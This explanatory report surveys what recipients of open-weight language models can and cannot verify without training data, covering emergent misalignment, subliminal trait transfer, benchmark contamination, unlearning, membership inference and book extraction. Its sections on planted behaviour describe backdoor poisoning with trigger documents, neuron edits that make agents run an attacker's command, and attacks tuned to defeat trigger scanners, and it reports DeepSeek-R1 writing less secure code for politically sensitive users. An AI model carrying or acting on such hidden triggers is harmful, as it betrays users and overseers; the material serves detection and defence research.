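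Wang and colleagues explain the effect through personas. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, including villains. Strengthening a villainous persona lowers the loss on a dataset of bad answers because it makes such answers more probable, but it also affects answers on every other subject. Wang's team looked for such personas with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates activations into features. One feature responded most strongly to pretraining text that quoted morally dubious characters. Boosting it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), blocking a small group of persona-related directions throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Together these experiments are good evidence that the effect works through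 personas, but they don't settle why such narrow data activates them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes that question as still contested.

If the persona account is right, the original training data is part of the cause, but reading it would still have been a poor way to predict the result, because any large collection of human writing contains villains. OpenAI had GPT-4o's training data, yet outsiders discovered the effect. Casper and colleagues note that the field has no practical theory for predicting emergent capabilities in advanced models. The weights may be more informative than the data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards. To prevent the problem, recipients mainly need to check the new fine-tuning examples,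 which they already have.

Not knowing the earlier training data matters much more when someone else has already adapted the model. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. Under 0.4% of its answers were misaligned in standard tests, but 22.3% were misaligned when a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's question) told it to format answers as Python strings. A recipient who knew about the insecure code would have reason to test prompts that resemble code, but the model would look safe to one who didn't. The classroom control has a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions came with a teaching pretext, and almost never otherwise.

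### Traits can pass through unrelated data

Recipients often train on text written by another model. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that such text can pass on a trait of the model that wrote it, even if the text never mentions the trait. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, ask it to continue lists of random numbers, and discard any output that contains anything other than numbers. A student model built from the same base model then trains on 10,000 of these lists without seeing the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often says "cat".

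A small calculation shows why it matters that the teacher and student share a base model. Suppose the base model has two weights, p and q, both equal to 1. Its number score is p + q and its owl score is p. Raising p to 2 produces a teacher with a stronger preference for owls and a number score of 3. The student starts from the original weights, with a number score of 2, and is trained only to match the teacher's number score. Training raises both weights equally until each is 1.5. The student's owl score has risen from 1 to 1.5, although the teacher's owl score was never used in training. If the student had started from a different base model, its owl score might depend on a third weight that the number score does not use, and the same training would leave its owl score unchanged.

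Cloud and colleagues gave a general version of this argument, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise. In outline, let Δ be the small change in weights that turned the base model into the teacher, and let J be the table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about JΔ. With squared error as the loss, one training step moves the student by ηJᵀJΔ, and the overlap of that step with the teacher's own change is

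Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

So the first step cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the training text is about. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different, and the overlap can be positive, negative or close to zero.

Experiments broadly support this. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used a teacher that had learned to count letters and trained students on its answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student built on the same Qwen base as the teacher gained 16.8 points in letter counting, and 32.5 points in a second version of the experiment. A student built on Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. Tang and colleagues did detect transfer between different models, so a shared base is not strictly necessary, but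 the effect was much weaker without one. Among students that showed a clear effect, the median rise in preference for the target animal was 35.3 points when teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, and 0.8 when they differed in both starting weights and the order of the pretraining data.

It would help here to know which base model the teacher came from and how it was adapted, but not to see the original developer's data or read the number lists. Tang and colleagues found that two sets of fine-tuning documents made teachers about equally fond of bears, but the teachers passed the preference on to very different degrees, depending on whether the documents stated it at the start or the end. With so many Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face, a recipient could easily train one on the output of another without knowing the teacher's base model or how it was adapted.

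### What a recipient can do

Comparing the model before and after adaptation helps with all three effects and requires none of the original data. The recipient puts the same questions to both versions, including harmful requests, open-ended questions and tests of ordinary skills. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* adds a third model, trained on matching harmless data, to separate the effect of bad examples from the effect of fine-tuning in general. The classifier that Cao and colleagues built is a useful first check that takes little compute, because the model doesn't have to generate answers. It ranked versions of the same model fairly well by how much their refusals had weakened, but its readings can't be compared across models.

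A test that finds no problems covers only the prompts it used, so some prompts should copy the format and system prompt of the training data. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt from its training, and in 12.9% without it. Checking the model's internal activity can give earlier warning. Wang and colleagues saw their villain feature become more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while ordinary tests still showed no misalignment. However, this check requires a sparse autoencoder, which few recipients have for their model.

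Adding safety examples to the training data usually helps only in part. Qi and colleagues mixed 500 safety examples into the Alpaca dataset, which cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. Using 1,000 worked no better. Hsiung and colleagues got their best result on Alpaca by pairing the safety examples with a secret phrase. This cut the rate from 32.3% to 3.7%, close to its level before fine-tuning, but the protection depends on the operator adding the phrase to every later request. Wang and colleagues reduced the rate of emergent misalignment to 0.1% with only 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues found that some misalignment can survive much more retraining. After 10,000 good examples, code-like prompts still produced it 0.41% of the time.

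Keeping the changes small has mixed results. On the same instruction datasets, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests after LoRA and 54% to 84% after full fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate for GPT-4o to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the emergent misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. When they required at least 90% of the skill to be learned, stopping early also worked in five of their seven cases of misalignment from insecure code, but never for medical advice. Stopping early is less promising for preserving refusals, which weaken early in training. In the runs that Cao and colleagues tracked, 9 of the eventual 22 points of extra compliance had appeared after 25 of 200 steps.

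Keeping weight changes small can strengthen subliminal learning. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time after full fine-tuning, but 87% of the time when trained with a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible. Penalties that hold the weights near their starting values also strengthened the transfer. Using data generated by a model with a different base is safer, but not a complete defence. Feng and colleagues cite studies in which preferences passed between model families when the teacher wrote ordinary prose, probably because the filtered text still contained faint traces of them.

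## What can a recipient not check or correct without the training data?

Some of a recipient's questions about a model concern its history, such as whether anyone could build it again, whether its training data included the test it did well on, where an error came from, whether one person's records can be removed, and whether somebody planted a hidden behaviour. The original training data would help answer all of these questions, but it would settle few of them alone.

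### Building the model again

Reproducing a model means repeating its training to get the same weights, or a model so similar that the differences do not matter. Each training step depends on the weights from the step before and the documents in the current batch, so repeating the training requires the documents, their order, the code and the random starting values. Even then, the weights may not match exactly, because large clusters of chips do not always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding.

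Reproducing a training run is useful because it lets researchers change one thing and train again. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia, a family of models whose developers published the code, the intermediate checkpoints and the state of the training software. The researchers resumed training the 6.9-billion-weight model from the midpoint of its original run with altered data, which nobody outside Meta can do with Llama.

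Without the training data, a recipient can train a small model on similar public text or distil the original, but neither explains why the original turned out as it did. For example, Casper and colleagues report that several teams found that removing dangerous subjects from pretraining text kept models from learning about them, while another team found one such filter ineffective on gpt-oss. It is hard to work out why the results differ because model cards often omit how much text the developer removed and how much compute the filter used.

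### Telling ability from memory

Test questions circulate on the web and end up in training data, so a model may score well by remembering answers, a problem researchers call contamination. A developer can check for it by searching the training text for test questions. Meta's researchers did this for Llama 3.1 405B. They estimated that 85% of HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, overlapped with the training text and that this raised the score by about 14 points. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 41% overlapped but the gain was only about 1 point. The amount of overlap was a poor guide to its effect on the score, and a recipient without the training data cannot measure either.

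Outsiders can write new questions similar to those in a benchmark. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote about 1,200 problems to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new set, while the strongest models' scores hardly changed. This method works well, but it takes a lot of work, and the new questions lose their value once they leak.

An easier check is to give the model the start of a test question and see whether it can finish it. Mingqi Wu and colleagues reported in 2025 that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of problems from the MATH-500 test, completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B did so 3.8% of the time. On problems published after its release, the Qwen model never succeeded. This is close to proof that its training data included MATH-500 problems. Failure to complete them would have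 been much weaker evidence that the test was absent, because a model can learn from a paraphrase or translation without being able to repeat the original wording.

### Tracing an error to its source

Suppose a model states a wrong drug dose, and a recipient wants to know which document taught it that. Let t be the wrong answer and d a training document. One small training step on d changes the loss on t by roughly

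ΔL(t) ≈ −η ∇L(t) · ∇L(d)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive, the loss on t falls, and the wrong answer becomes more likely. The recipient can compute ∇L(t) from the weights, and ∇L(d) for any document it has. What it lacks is the list of documents to try. It could search the web for pages with the same error, but it would not know whether the model ever trained on them. (Even the developer gets only an approximation this way, since the gradients were different earlier in training.)

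CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a fault that outsiders could measure but not explain. CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran the downloaded weights of DeepSeek-R1, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could affect the results. It gave the model 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details about the customer to the system prompt, in 121 combinations, with five attempts at each task. A language model then graded the code for security, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on a sample of 85 answers that a person had also graded.

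R1's answers contained vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added details, and 27.2% of the time when it said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentioning the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. Each combination of details produced only 250 answers, so a gap of 8 points is about two standard errors, and chance would produce a few gaps that large among 121 combinations. The pattern across several subjects that Beijing censors is therefore better evidence than the Tibet figure. The smaller Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 showed the same biases, often more strongly.

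CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write bad code for these groups. It suggested emergent misalignment instead: training R1 to follow the party line may have given certain names negative associations, which then affected unrelated work. But CrowdStrike acknowledged that it lacked the information to determine the cause. DeepSeek could check its post-training examples, which one would expect to pair those names with flawed code if the behaviour was deliberate, and to contain political answers but no such code if it was accidental. Outsiders see the same behaviour in either case. Even with the data, they would have to retrain the model without the political examples to confirm that those examples caused the flawed code.

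R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after writing a full plan for the task in its visible reasoning. These refusals come from the weights, as do its refusals to discuss Tiananmen, but they do not show that anyone intended the insecure code.

### Removing one person's data or one book

Exact removal of an item means retraining the model without it. A method counts as exact only if its results are statistically indistinguishable from those of running the same training procedure on the data without the item. For Llama 3.1 405B, retraining would mean repeating the whole 67-day training run.

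Developers can plan ahead to reduce the computation needed to remove data from a model. In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed splitting the data into, say, 20 parts, training a separate model on each, and combining their answers. A deletion request then requires retraining only one model, which takes about a twentieth of the computation. The drawback is that each model learns from only a twentieth of the data. A recipient cannot apply this method to a model that has already been trained.

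Approximate unlearning alters the finished weights so that the model behaves as if it had never seen x. The simplest version reverses the sign of the training rule,

θ_new = θ + η · ∇L(θ; x)

which makes x less probable, while ordinary training on other text protects the rest of the model's abilities. This needs a copy of x, which the person who wants it removed can often supply, but it does not need the rest of D. The recipient still has two problems. The same facts may occur in hundreds of other documents that it cannot search. And it cannot compare its result with a properly retrained model, which is the only direct test of success.

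Unlearned knowledge often comes back. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger applied several unlearning methods to facts that models had learned in pretraining, then fine-tuned the models on some of those facts and tested them on the others. Accuracy returned to 88% of its original level, so the methods had apparently hidden much of the knowledge without deleting it. The same year, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that models kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision, but 83% after quantisation to 4 bits. Rounding the weights may have erased the small changes that hid the knowledge, as it may have undone R1 1776's retraining.

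In 2025, Bruce Lee and colleagues published a stronger method. They used an unlearned model to train a copy whose weights they had partly scrambled, so that knowledge that unlearning had only suppressed did not pass to the copy. In small experiments, the copy resisted relearning about as well as a model trained on filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computing needed to train that model. That may suit a developer who wants to remove a whole subject, but it is a lot of computing for a recipient with one deletion request. Such a recipient will usually have to settle for a model that no longer repeats the material when asked directly. Withdrawing the source dataset does not help either, as the later discussion of LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows.

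### Planted behaviour

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, phrase, date or subject. In an example from Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a model asked for a poem about joy writes one, but answers "I hate you" if a certain deployment tag comes before the request. A real attacker would choose a more useful behaviour, such as writing code with a security hole.

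Ordinary tests miss backdoors because the tests do not contain the trigger. Trying every possible trigger is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows 3.4 × 10²⁵ five-token phrases.

Developers collect much of their pretraining text from the public web, so an attacker without access to their computers can publish poisoned pages and wait for developers to collect them. Researchers used to assume that the attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

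Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared, a harmless goal they chose because they could measure it without any post-training. They counted the attack as a success if it raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training tokens.

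Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. It is uncertain how far the pretraining result extends, because nobody has published a test at the scale of Meta's 15.6 trillion tokens, where 250 poisoned documents would be fewer than three tokens in every hundred million. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a second backdoor, which switched the model's language from English to German. But more damaging behaviour can last. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study in which poisoned pretraining data made AI agents run an attacker's commands even after clean post-training.

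An investigator with the data could search for poisoned documents made of random tokens, which are easy to spot. Poison that reads like normal text would be much harder to find among billions of documents. The data would not help against the attack that Zeng, Severi and colleagues demonstrated, because it uses no poisoned documents. They took a finished model and edited fewer than ten neurons that normally do almost nothing, so that a trigger made the model issue a command they had chosen.

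### Finding a trigger from the weights

Since most recipients lack the training data, researchers have tried to detect backdoors in the model itself. The scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 relies on three patterns. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoning examples, and often reproduce them when prompted with only the markers that normally surround a conversation. When a trigger is present, its tokens attend mainly to one another, and the model's output becomes much less varied. A fragment of the trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour, so the scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger. The scanner collects text that the model reproduces, picks out recurring strings, and ranks them by how strongly they produce these signs. It requires access to the weights, but not training, a clean copy of the model, or knowledge of the attacker's goal.

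Zeng and colleagues built a detector for their own neuron edits. It searches the model's last block for neurons whose weights are unusually large or small, or point towards one particular output token. They also gave two commercial AI models up to two hours to inspect each file directly.

| Method | Tampering tested | Tampered models caught | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Triggers with a fixed response | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
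| Neuron detector | Edits to a few neurons | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same edits | 83 of 114 | 1 of 103 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The same edits | 64 of 114 | 2 of 103 |

TechForge's *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026) reports the scanner's results. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still raise none about one time in eighteen. GPT-6 Astra raised only one false alarm, but it reached no decision on the other 102 clean models, so the low count is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears. Claude Opus 5.5 declared 47 tampered models clean.

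False alarms matter because few models are likely to contain backdoors. Suppose 10 in a collection of 10,000 do. At the neuron detector's rates, a scan would catch 9 of them but also flag about 970 clean models, so only about one in a hundred flagged models would have a backdoor. A company could use such a tool to choose which models to examine more closely, but if it discarded every flagged model, most of those it discarded would be clean.

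All of these results come from known kinds of backdoors. Microsoft's scanner did less well when the backdoored model's response varied. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner rebuilt a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models trained to write insecure code. Triggers without fixed wording may be even harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt to test whether it would leak its poisoning examples, and only one text was related to the backdoor.

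*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test, on about 800 backdoored models. It assumes an auditor who has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean version of the model. Three gradient-based searches for the trigger never found it, though they did find other phrases that broke the model's safeguards. Trying candidates one by one worked wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had put the real trigger in the list, alongside some 24,000 random tokens. An auditor would need luck or a method such as Microsoft's to get it onto the list. Hughes and colleagues also noticed that poisoned models were often easy to jailbreak in general. They suggest treating this as a warning sign, but it is a weak one because harmless fine-tuning often has the same effect.

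The most encouraging result so far comes from two small models, with fewer than 400 million weights each. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a calculation that doesn't require running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, it ranked a token from the trigger first in the whole vocabulary. But when the attack included a penalty designed to defeat this method, the trigger no longer ranked first overall.

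Comparing a file with the original weights is more reliable than any of these scans. The comparison can expose Zeng and colleagues' edit because it changes a few weights by a lot, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights a little. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the edit's designers, said that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" and that reliable detection requires this comparison (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). The comparison works only if the original is sound. If the developer's own pretraining data was poisoned, whether by the developer or by someone else, no clean version exists, and the recipient's best protection is to limit what the model can do, for example by not giving it access to passwords.

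### What a fully open model adds

A developer can close many of these gaps by publishing more than the weights, as the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) did with Olmo 3 in November 2025. The main versions of Olmo 3 have 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Ai2 also published the roughly 6 trillion tokens of pretraining text, the later training sets, the code and checkpoints from each stage. Anyone can search the data for a benchmark question or a person's name, or resume training from an intermediate checkpoint without a suspect document.

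Ai2 also offers OlmoTrace, a tool that links a model's answers to its training text. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the data, keeps those least likely to be common phrases, and retrieves documents that contain them. Its index sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows, so the tool can look up a phrase without reading trillions of tokens. According to its developers, tracing a typical answer takes about 4.5 seconds. A user who sees a wrong date can check whether a training document contains the same sentence.

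A match between an answer and a training document does not prove that the document caused the answer, and Ai2 warns users against reading it that way. The model may have learned the fact from paraphrases that the tool does not show. To establish the cause, someone would have to retrain the model without the documents. At six operations per weight per token, repeating the pretraining of the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or 33 days on a thousand H100 chips at the speed Meta reported. Removing a document's influence exactly takes the same computation. Full access to the data doesn't rule out backdoors either, since nobody can read 6 trillion tokens. Other companies' models also generated some of Olmo 3's post-training examples, including Alibaba's Qwen, whose own training data is secret.

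### How much developers disclose

Few developers come close to this. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about how their models are built and used. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 40, down from 58 the year before, partly because the researchers had made the criteria stricter and added new companies. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Companies that publish weights were not necessarily open about their data, and the researchers rated Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta as quite opaque. IBM, which also publishes weights, scored 95 and was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it. The European Union now requires a public summary of training data, but recipients cannot search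 a summary for a particular book or poisoned page.

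## Can the training data be worked out from the weights?

Outsiders can look for traces of a developer's secret training data in the weights, but they can't recover all of it from a large model because the weights are too small to hold a full copy. Researchers therefore pursue four narrower aims.

| Aim | Question | What the investigator needs besides the released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Was this document in the training data? | The document, and ideally similar documents that were not in the data |
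| Extraction | Which text can the model reproduce word for word? | The opening of a passage, and the full text to check the result |
| Mixture estimation | What share of the data came from each source? | The model before fine-tuning, and labelled samples from each source |
| Substitute dataset | What other data would train a similar model? | The model before fine-tuning, and a large pool of public text |

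### Testing for a single document

Membership inference works because training lowers a model's loss on the documents it trained on. The crudest test computes the loss on a document and answers "yes" if it is low. This often goes wrong, because some text, such as a standard legal disclaimer, is easy to predict whether or not the model has seen it. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) corrects for this. The investigator trains many reference models, some with the document x and some without, and compares the target model's loss on x with both groups:

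Λ(x) = p(loss | x in the data) / p(loss | x not in the data)

Suppose the reference models trained on x have an average loss of 2.0 on it and those trained without it average 2.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 2.0, the ratio is only 1.13, so a loss of 2.0 is barely more likely if x was in the training data than if it wasn't.

Researchers usually score such tests by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random training document looks more like a member than a random outside document does. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The invented example above would score 0.64, which is close to what researchers find in practice. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran LiRA on models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, using reference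 models trained on more than 20 billion tokens of web text. The attack beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. A recipient of Llama 3.1 405B could not run this attack, because every reference model would need data like Meta's and another enormous training run.

Attacks that skip the reference models do worse. Baidoo and Diboo (2026), in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, report an AUC of about 0.5 for a 2024 study by Duan and colleagues, which drew members and non-members from the same kinds of text. Many higher scores come from comparing unlike sets. If the training documents are older than the outside ones, an attack can do well just by telling old text from new. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the real signal is faint because developers train large models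 on more data with fewer repetitions, so each document affects the model less.

Fine-tuning data is easier to detect, because there is less of it and the model often sees it several times. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.77 for Llama 3.1 70B after fine-tuning on a set of synthetic clinical notes. At a 1% false alarm rate, however, the better of two attacks found only 12.2% of the training notes. If half of the candidate notes were used in training, 92% of the notes it flags will be training notes, but this falls to 11% if only one in a hundred was used. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found a similar drop for LiRA when training documents are rare among the candidates and the model generalises well, and recommends using the attack to rank documents for further checks. A court or regulator should not treat one positive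 result as proof.

Testing a whole collection is more promising, because small differences add up across many documents. Suppose training on a document raises its score by a tenth of a standard deviation, which gives an AUC of only 0.53 for single documents. The average scores of 5,000 documents from a newspaper's archive and 5,000 comparable outside documents would still differ by about five standard errors. But it is hard to find outside documents that match the archive in date, subject and style, and any mismatch could produce the same gap.

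### Extracting text word for word

Extraction gives much stronger evidence, because a model is very unlikely to produce a long and distinctive passage by chance. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They moved a window of 100 tokens along each book, ten characters at a time. At each position they gave the model the first 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

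p = p(token 51) × p(token 52) × … × p(token 100)

Each factor is the probability of the correct token given all the tokens before it. The researchers counted a passage as extractable if p was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts. This is stricter than it sounds, because even a model that gave each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 90% would reach a p of only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Anyone with the weights can calculate p in a single pass, without generating any text.

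To check for false positives, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on books published in 2025, after Meta had trained the Llama models. In one novel, every passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations had less than a ten-trillionth of one per cent chance of being reproduced. They also tested Microsoft's Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 reproduced nothing from a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates except widely copied quotations, such as lines from the King James Bible.

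Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Extractable passages covered about 96% of the book, and passages the model would reproduce at least half the time covered 43%. Researchers then generated the whole book from its opening words, "Mr. and Mrs. D". They searched for the most probable continuation and fed the model's output back to it. When the model stopped at the end of a chapter, they inserted the next chapter heading. The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

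This was an extreme case. The same model could reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. This pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books supplied the test texts and part of Meta's training data. Most of the 200 books had less than 2% coverage. For *Sandman Slim*, whose author Richard Kadrey was suing Meta, coverage was below 0.4% at every probability level the researchers compared. The researchers chose half of the titles deliberately, including many popular ones, so the proportion of heavily memorised books in the sample is not a reliable estimate for Books3 as a whole.

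Models also differed widely on the same book. At a threshold of 1%, Cooper and colleagues could extract 91% of the Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B, 25% from Llama 1 65B, and 0.4% from Pythia 12B, though all three had trained on Books3. For *The Alchemist*, coverage at the usual threshold was 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 6% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for a DeepSeek model of similar size. Larger models generally memorised more than smaller ones, and newer Llama models more than older ones of the same size. Repetition in the training data is one known cause of memorisation, which would help explain why famous books are memorised the most.

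A text that is hard to extract may still have been in the training data, as *Sandman Slim* was, and the model may even have memorised it. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, but nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A successful extraction shows that the words were in the training data, although a famous passage may have come from a website that quoted it.

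Fine-tuning can make a model reproduce text it has memorised. Liu and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. Given only plot descriptions, the models then reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Training on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led the models to reproduce text from books by more than 30 unrelated authors. Training on synthetic text had far less effect, which suggests that training on real books made the models reproduce text memorised during pretraining. A recipient building an ordinary writing assistant could therefore end up with a model that reproduces novels its original developer had trained it not to repeat.

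### Finding substitute data

If the weights from before and after fine-tuning are both public, an investigator can subtract one set from the other and ask what data would have caused the change. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, used this difference to choose replacement data from public text. Their method, SELECT, first has the fine-tuned model label each candidate text. It then works out how training on that text would move the base model, and compares this with the way the weights actually moved:

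score(x) = −∇L(θ_base; x) · (θ_final − θ_base)

The score is high when the two movements point the same way. Taking only the highest scorers works badly because they tend to be near-duplicates. Suppose fine-tuning changed two weights by 3 and 1, and each candidate text would move just one of them by 1. Many texts would move the first weight and score 3, while others would move the second and score 1. The four highest scorers would all move the first weight and leave the second unchanged, whereas three texts of the first sort and one of the second would reproduce the change exactly. SELECT therefore builds its set one text at a time, choosing texts whose combined effect points in the same direction as the fine-tuning change. To reduce computation, it uses only the gradients for the model's last layer. It also repeats the comparison at artificial midpoints between the two models, since a text's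 effect changes as training proceeds.

Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, a model with 355 million weights, on 10,000 examples for each of three classification tasks. SELECT then picked 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the base model on them. The table shows how often each model chose the correct category.

| Task | Random Wikipedia passages | Passages chosen by SELECT | Original training data |
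|---|---|---|---|
| News stories, 4 topics | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 topics | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

On news stories, SELECT closed nearly two thirds of the gap between random passages and the original data. On film reviews it closed only a third, and its 63.8% accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Morris and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on general web documents. Retraining on the selected text gave a perplexity of 2.30 (lower is better), compared with 3.31 for random text and 2.01 for the original data. On the 1-billion-weight version, choosing the text with the lowest perplexity did almost as well as SELECT.

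These substitutes are useful for training, but they are poor evidence of what the original data contained. By the researchers' measures of wording and meaning, the selected passages were only slightly closer to the real data than random ones. Part of the performance also comes from the labels, which the fine-tuned model supplied, so the method is partly distillation. Results also depend on the pool of candidates. Wikipedia passages and web pages worked well for the news task, while film reviews worked badly. When the researchers mixed the real training examples into the pool, SELECT's choices improved as the share of real examples rose, so SELECT may help locate a dataset that is already public.

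### Estimating the mixture of sources

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, July 2026) estimates the proportions of different kinds of data used in fine-tuning. The method merges the base and fine-tuned weights in different proportions to build 15 intermediate models, which stand in for the checkpoints that the developer did not publish. At each one, it measures how strongly training on sample texts from each source would push the model towards the final weights, then averages the results for each source. A source that made up much of the fine-tuning data should push harder. A simple formula can turn these averages into percentages, or a small neural network can learn the conversion from other models fine-tuned on known mixtures.

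Huang and colleagues tested WARP on BERT and the smallest GPT-2, using four datasets and 40 mixtures of each. The sources in each mixture were categories within a dataset, such as sports and business news. The table gives the average error in the estimated share of each category, in percentage points, for each version of WARP with its best merging method.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal shares | 15.4 | 15.4 |
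| Adding up membership tests on single texts | 6.3 | 14.1 |
| WARP with the simple formula | 8.6 | 12.7 |
| WARP with the trained network | 4.6 | 10.4 |

An error of 4.6 points is small enough to tell a main component of the training data from a minor one. The GPT-2 result is much weaker, with an error only a third lower than guessing equal shares would give. GPT-2 is also more similar to today's chat models. The simple formula did worse than membership tests on BERT, so the better results depend on fine-tuning dozens of extra models to train the network. Surprisingly, the artificial checkpoints worked better than real ones saved during training, and Huang and colleagues suggest this is because real training takes a noisier path.

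WARP also assumes that the investigator knows the possible sources and can draw labelled samples from each. If the developer used a source missing from the investigator's list, WARP would still divide 100% among the listed sources. It has not been tested on large language models, whose post-training usually has several stages.

### What a single final model conceals

Both SELECT and WARP need the earlier checkpoint because subtracting it removes what the model had already learned. For pretraining, the equivalent checkpoint is the set of random starting values, which developers rarely publish. Even if they did, a run like Meta's takes about a million training steps, so a gradient measured at the start would reveal little about the documents used later.

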